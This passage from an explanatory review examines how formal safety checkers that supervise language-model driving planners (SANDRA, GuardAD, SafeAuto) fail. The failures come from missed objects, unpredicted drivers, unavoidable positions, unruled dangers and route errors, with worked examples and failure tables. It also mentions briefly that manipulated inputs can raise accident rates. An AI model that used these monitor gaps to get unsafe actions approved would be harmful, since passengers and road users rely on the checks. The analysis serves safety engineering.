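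DiLu writes a correction only after a crash. A checker could supply far more cases without any crashes, since every rejection comes with a scene, a rejected maneuver and usually a reason. It could also test the corrected maneuver before the system stored it. However, the stored corrections would reflect the checker's mistakes. If it often rejected safe lane changes, the model would learn not to propose them.

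### Changing the model itself

A retrained model does not have to search for a lesson at every decision. In *Intend, Reflect, Refine* (2026), a vision-language model writes reflections on a base planner's trajectories. The driving model trains on both these reflections and ordinary trajectories, and then undergoes reinforcement learning.

First proposals improved most clearly in the models that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned for SANDRA, but they used recorded human driving as training data, not rejected proposals. To learn whether rejections are useful training data, researchers would have to compare a model trained on human driving alone with a copy also trained on rejected proposals and their corrections.

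A retrained model also needs new tests, because its old rejection rate no longer applies. *Intend, Reflect, Refine* recommends controlled releases over continual training in individual vehicles. If each car were updated separately, the cars could end up with different models, and engineers would learn little about the others from testing one.

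## What the checker cannot catch

Feedback and retraining both start from rejections, so they can't help with an unsafe maneuver that the checker accepts. Such a maneuver can pass because perception missed an object, because another driver did something the system didn't predict, or because no rule describes the danger. Sometimes the checker correctly rejects every proposal, but the car is already in a position where the fallback can't prevent a crash. The checker can also accept a safe maneuver that makes the car miss its exit.

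### The failures left over in GuardAD's tests

GuardAD provides the most detailed evidence on which dangers get through. Zhang and colleagues sorted DriveLM's failures on the VRU-Accident videos into four types. The first is breaking an explicit traffic rule, such as running a red light. The second is failures caused by others moving suddenly, such as a pedestrian running into the road or a car cutting in. The third is the model's own decision errors, which are unsafe actions that involve no broken rule and no sudden move by anyone else. The fourth covers all remaining cases.

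| Type of failure | No checker | SafeAuto | GuardAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule violation | 1,395 | 617 (−56%) | 369 (−74%) |
| Sudden move by others | 1,316 | 1,178 (−10%) | 451 (−66%) |
| Model's own decision error | 1,302 | 1,363 (+5%) | 1,055 (−19%) |
| Other | 2,400 | 2,456 (+2%) | 1,685 (−30%) |
| Total | 6,413 | 5,614 (−12%) | 3,560 (−44%) |

The table apparently adds up ten runs of the 1,000-video benchmark. The team ran each experiment ten times, and the totals divided by 10,000 match GPT-4o's accident rates of 64.13, 56.14 and 35.61 percent. GuardAD's 1,055 decision errors would then be about 106 per run, probably in many of the same videos each time. These errors are also GPT-4o's judgments of what would have happened, since no car carried out the answers.

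How much a checker reduces each kind of failure depends on which predicates it has. SafeAuto, which has no predicates for other road users, more than halved rule violations but reduced failures from sudden moves by only a tenth. GuardAD, which tracks other road users, reduced those failures by two thirds.

Neither checker reduced the model's own decision errors much, partly because of how Zhang and colleagues define them. They count an unsafe action as a rule violation if an explicit traffic rule covers it, so decision errors are by definition cases that break no such rule. A rule-based checker will tend to do badly on them, so the number that remains is more informative than the small reduction. With GuardAD, decision errors and the "other" type make up 77 percent of all failures, compared with 58 percent without a checker.

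SafeAuto's small increases may come from failures changing type rather than from new accidents. If a car runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the failure counts as a rule violation, because that type takes priority over the others. If the checker makes the car slow down for the light but it still hits the cyclist, the same video counts as another type. Something similar may have happened with Code-as-Monitor, a safeguard designed for robots that Zhang and colleagues also tested. It reduced total failures by 144, but failures from sudden moves rose by 186.

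The "other" type is the largest and the hardest to interpret. It includes wrongly recognized predicates, ambiguous instructions, and errors in translating the model's answer into an action. When the translation is wrong, the checker tests a different action from the one the model chose. Even a correct translation may not match how the car moves. In ReactBench-AD, Theodoridis and colleagues explicitly told two versions of Alpamayo, Nvidia's driving model, to stop immediately. Most of the planned trajectories still ran into the obstacle, though a checker that tested only the word "stop" would have approved them all.

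### Objects that perception misses or misreads

All of these checkers test a proposed maneuver against a record of the objects around the car. If a cyclist is missing from that record, no planner, reachable set or rule can take the cyclist into account.

SANDRA uses one list of detected obstacles to produce both the text for GPT-4o and the forbidden regions for the reachability check. If a vehicle is missing from the list, GPT-4o can propose accelerating and the check can accept it. Two separate perception systems would be less likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

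ReactBench-AD gives some evidence that a separate detector would help. Theodoridis and colleagues ran an ordinary object detector separately from the driving models, and it found the inserted objects in 99.3 percent of the front-camera images. A checker with this detector would have had the obstacle on its list in nearly every case. But the objects were clearly visible, and the researchers did not connect the detector to a checker. Darkness, fog or a parked van in the way would make detection harder, and a checker also needs the object's distance and speed.

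Misjudging an object's speed can be as bad as missing the object. On scenes from Nvidia's own dataset, Alpamayo 1.5's output described the inserted car as stationary in only 33 percent of cases, and Alpamayo 2's did so in 24 percent. Alpamayo 1.5 usually generated an instruction to keep its distance, as it would behind a moving car.

Suppose a checker makes the same mistake. The ego vehicle is traveling at 10 m/s, 10 m behind a stationary car, but the checker's input lists that car as also moving at 10 m/s. With the values Lin and colleagues use, the safe-distance formula requires 8.2 m behind a car moving at 10 m/s, so the checker accepts the 10 m gap. The formula requires 12.3 m behind a stationary car. If the ego vehicle reacts after 0.4 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s², it hits the stationary car at about 5 m/s.

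Deliberately manipulated inputs can also raise accident rates, even when a checker is in place.

### Drivers who leave the prediction

A checker can have a perfect list of objects and still mispredict where they will go. Even set-based prediction can fail this way if it assumes that other drivers obey the law.

For example, suppose the ego vehicle is approaching a green light at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h. A car on the cross street is approaching its red light at the same speed, and both are 28 m from the point where their paths cross. If the prediction assumes that the other driver will stop, the region predicted for that car ends at the stop line, and the checker accepts KEEP. If the driver runs the light instead, the cars collide two seconds later.

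Repeating the check several times per second may not help. Suppose the stop line is 5 m before the crossing point, and the prediction assumes the other car will stop at the line until it no longer can. If that car can brake at 12 m/s², as Lin and colleagues allow for other vehicles, the assumption is dropped when the car is 8.2 m from the line, or 13.2 m from the crossing point. The ego vehicle is then also 13.2 m from the crossing point. It needs 16.3 m to stop at 6 m/s², so the checker rejects the maneuver too late for braking alone to stop the ego vehicle in time.

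GuardAD's 451 remaining failures from sudden moves are harder to attribute. Its memory can't help with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, because it holds no earlier observations of the pedestrian. Some of these accidents may have been unavoidable even for an experienced human driver.

### When no safe action is left

A checker can reject every dangerous proposal and the car can still crash, because a rejection only helps if something safer is available. For a person who appears in the lane, one can calculate when braking stops being enough. If the car would reach the person after τ seconds at its current speed v, the person is v · τ meters away. With a delay t_d and braking b, the car can stop in time only if

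v · t_d + v² / (2b) ≤ v · τ

Dividing by v and rearranging gives

v ≤ 2b · (τ − t_d)

The table gives the highest speed at which the car can still stop. The middle column assumes no delay and braking of 8 m/s², which Theodoridis and colleagues describe as a common estimate of the maximum on a dry road. The right column uses the braking limit and reaction time in SANDRA's safe-distance rule.

| Time until the car reaches the person | 8 m/s², no delay | 6 m/s², 0.4 s delay |
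|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 29 km/h | 4 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 58 km/h | 26 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 86 km/h | 48 km/h |
| 2.0 s | 115 km/h | 69 km/h |

At 50 km/h in a city, a car with SANDRA's values can't stop in time for someone who appears 1.5 seconds ahead. It might be able to swerve, but most fallbacks in these systems only brake in the current lane. A fallback that starts only after the language model has answered adds the model's response time to the 0.4-second delay.

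SANDRA's tests include one such crash, in the version with most-likely prediction and traffic rules, which used the fallback on a quarter of all time steps. Lin and colleagues explain that the fallback can fail when the car already has no safe action left. One crash can't establish how often this happens, but it does show that frequent use of the fallback doesn't rule out a collision.

The checker has to act earlier, by refusing maneuvers that lead into such positions. A following-distance rule does this for a car ahead. For hidden pedestrians, the equivalent would be a speed limit that depends on how much of the roadside the sensors can see. SANDRA's speed rule includes a limit based on how far ahead the sensors can see, but a clear view along the lane doesn't reveal someone standing between two parked vans.

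Braking to a stop can also put the car in danger, for example in the fast lane of a highway. Lin and colleagues suggest that on highways, the car could instead end its planned maneuver by switching to an adaptive cruise controller that engineers have proved correct, which would keep it moving at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. This works well in ordinary traffic, but it requires the gap to be safe already when the controller takes over.

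### Dangers without a rule

The logic in SafeAuto and GuardAD permits whatever no rule forbids. Suppose a truck ahead has a loose strap and its load is starting to slip. The truck is at a legal distance and moving steadily, so no predicate describes anything unusual. A person would drop back or change lanes, and a vision-language model might too if it notices the strap. But if the model proposes staying behind the truck at the same distance, the checker will approve it.

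Geometric checkers need fewer rules to prevent collisions. A reachability check treats a fallen mattress like any other obstacle once it is on the list of detected objects. But the check can also miss dangers that aren't obstacles, such as ice.

SANDRA's prompt includes the weather, but the reachability calculation in Lin and colleagues' tests always assumes that the car can brake at 6 m/s². Suppose the car is traveling at 20 m/s toward a stationary queue 50 m away and can brake at only 3 m/s² on a slippery road. The safe-distance formula requires 41.3 m, so the car passes the check. It actually needs 74.7 m to react and stop, and it reaches the queue at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h. GPT-4o might propose slowing down much earlier if the prompt says the road is icy, but if GPT-4o doesn't, the check won't reject the maneuver.

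An engineer could fix this by lowering the braking limit in bad weather, and could also add a predicate for insecure loads, but someone has to think of each danger beforehand. Wang and colleagues give rare, unforeseen situations as a main reason for using a language model, and those are the situations that a rule is least likely to cover.

A rule can also exist and require too little, like SafeAuto's formula for red lights. Zhang and colleagues print a formula for stop signs with the same weakness:

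StopSign(x) ⇒ Stop(x) ∨ Decelerate(x) ∧ ¬PullOver(x)

where ¬ means "not". The usual reading is that the car must either stop, or slow down without pulling over. A car that slows from 40 to 30 km/h and drives through the intersection satisfies it.

In GuardAD, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their predicates do not fully cover the model's own decision errors, and they list better coverage as future work. More predicates should help, but each new rule may also reject some safe maneuvers, and nobody can list every way a decision might be bad.

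### Safe maneuvers that are wrong for the trip

Computer scientists distinguish *safety* properties, which require that something bad never happens, from *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens. A car that never leaves the garage can stay safe forever, but it never reaches its destination. The checkers in these systems mostly test safety over the next few seconds. Reaching the right address is a liveness property, which a test covering only a few seconds cannot establish.

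Suppose the car is in the left lane of a highway at 25 m/s, and its exit is 800 m ahead on the right. The maneuver KEEP and FOLLOW-LANE is safe at each step. With a decision every 0.2 seconds, the checker can approve it 160 times in a row, and the car misses the exit even though the model never proposed anything unsafe. SANDRA can take a route from a navigation system as input, but the prompt template that Lin and colleagues print has no field for the destination. If the model instead suddenly proposes crossing three lanes to reach the exit, the checker may reject the proposal at every step until it is too late.

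In recorded urban scenes where the human driver changed lanes, the model's three proposals nearly always included a safe one, but they included the driver's own choice in only 20 percent of moves to the right and 33.9 percent of moves to the left. These percentages rest on very few lane changes, and the driver's choice wasn't necessarily the only sensible one. Still, the driver presumably knew where the car was going, and the model had no access to that information, which may partly explain the mismatch.

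A checker can block a wrong turn because it is dangerous, without recognizing that it leads the wrong way. On one route in the CARLA simulator, the model was about to turn right by mistake, and GuardAD intervened to prevent a collision. If the side street had been empty, the turn might have satisfied every constraint, and the car would have driven safely down the wrong road. GuardAD has predicates for signs, lights and other road users, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its rules don't fully cover open-ended driving intentions.

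The checker also cannot enforce a passenger's request unless it has a rule that covers it. If someone feels sick and asks for a gentle ride, a checker without a comfort rule will accept hard acceleration on an empty road. The request then affects the choice of maneuver only through the language model's ranking.

### What better prediction and verified fallbacks can fix

Defenders of formal methods can fairly blame weak checkers for the failures that involve other drivers or positions with no way out. Set-based prediction combined with a verified fallback would have prevented many of the crashes described so far, if the premises of SANDRA's guarantee hold.

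A checker can't widen its predicted regions to cover everything another car might do. On a two-lane country road, an oncoming car whose side is one meter from the center line can reach it in about 0.7 seconds with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². If both cars are traveling at 25 m/s, they get 35 m closer in that time. A prediction that allowed for this would put every oncoming car in the ego vehicle's lane. The checker would then reject every proposal, and stopping wouldn't help, because the oncoming car could hit a stationary one. To drive on such a road at all, the ego vehicle has to assume that other drivers mostly stay on their side.

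Neither method can add a missed cyclist to the list of objects, detect ice or locate the exit. Separate sensors and detectors can reduce the number of missed objects. Route errors may be easier to address, because SANDRA's logic can already express a requirement to end up in a particular lane, and a navigation program could add that requirement well before an exit. The system would have to drop the requirement when the lane change isn't safe, even if that makes the trip longer. The model's own decision errors have no comparable remedy, because most of them occur in cases that nobody has described precisely enough to write a formula.

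### What simulation hides

Most of the evidence that checkers work comes from simulators, which remove some of these problems. Highway-env supplies the exact position and speed of every car, so perception can't fail. On a road, small sensor errors add up. When a car follows another and both are moving at 20 m/s, SANDRA's distance rule requires a gap of 24.7 m. If the sensors overestimate the lead car's speed by 1 m/s, the required gap falls to 23.0 m. If they also overestimate the gap by 1 m, the checker accepts a real gap as small as 22.0 m.

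The other cars are also unusually well behaved. In highway-env they follow the *intelligent driver model*, a standard car-following formula. In its usual form, it sets a car's acceleration to

a = a_max · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

where a_max is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ the speed its driver would like, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap the driver wants. The wanted gap grows with speed and with how fast the car is closing in. If the ego vehicle cuts in and leaves only half the wanted gap, the last term becomes 4, and the car behind immediately brakes at three to four times a_max, unless the simulator limits its braking. This driver never looks at a phone and has no reaction time.

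A checker can approve lane changes that are too tight without causing collisions, because the surrounding cars make room. The formula that controls those cars also doesn't make them brake hard on an open road, so emergency stops are rare.

The highway tests have no pedestrians, and the CARLA episodes with a world model had only a few, so a driving system could handle people badly and still do well in such tests. ReactBench-AD shows how this can happen on real images. Over ReCogDrive's three stages of training, its score for ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then to 90.8, while the safety gained from reacting to a stationary car at low speed fell from 10.4 percentage points to 4.9 and then to 3.3. The change between the first two stages may have another cause, because the part of the model that outputs the trajectory also changed, but a better score on routine driving didn't bring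 better reactions to hazards.

Tests on recorded video fill some of these gaps. The VRU-Accident videos are real footage of pedestrians and of mistakes by other drivers, but the model's answer can't change what happens in them. None of the tests described so far combines real camera images, traffic that reacts to the car, and a checker that can block the model's choice.

### Road tests

Lin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both leave real-road tests to future work, but a commercial system already uses a similar combination. NVIDIA describes the driving software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end AI system that does the main driving, with a conventional safety system running beside it as a guardrail. NVIDIA says Alpamayo runs on the AI side, and the conventional side has its own safety-certified perception and planning, which could help with objects the model misses. *自動運転AI「Alpamayo」を体験、考えて走るAIの実力…GTC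 2026* (Response.jp, 2026) describes a 40-minute ride near San José in March 2026, during which staff confirmed that the two systems run in parallel. An NVIDIA driver was on board, and the product is driver assistance that a person has to supervise. Alpamayo plans trajectories instead of choosing from a list of maneuvers. These accounts show that the combination runs in a real car in traffic, but they don't include how often the conventional system overruled Alpamayo, how often the driver took over, or which dangers both systems missed.
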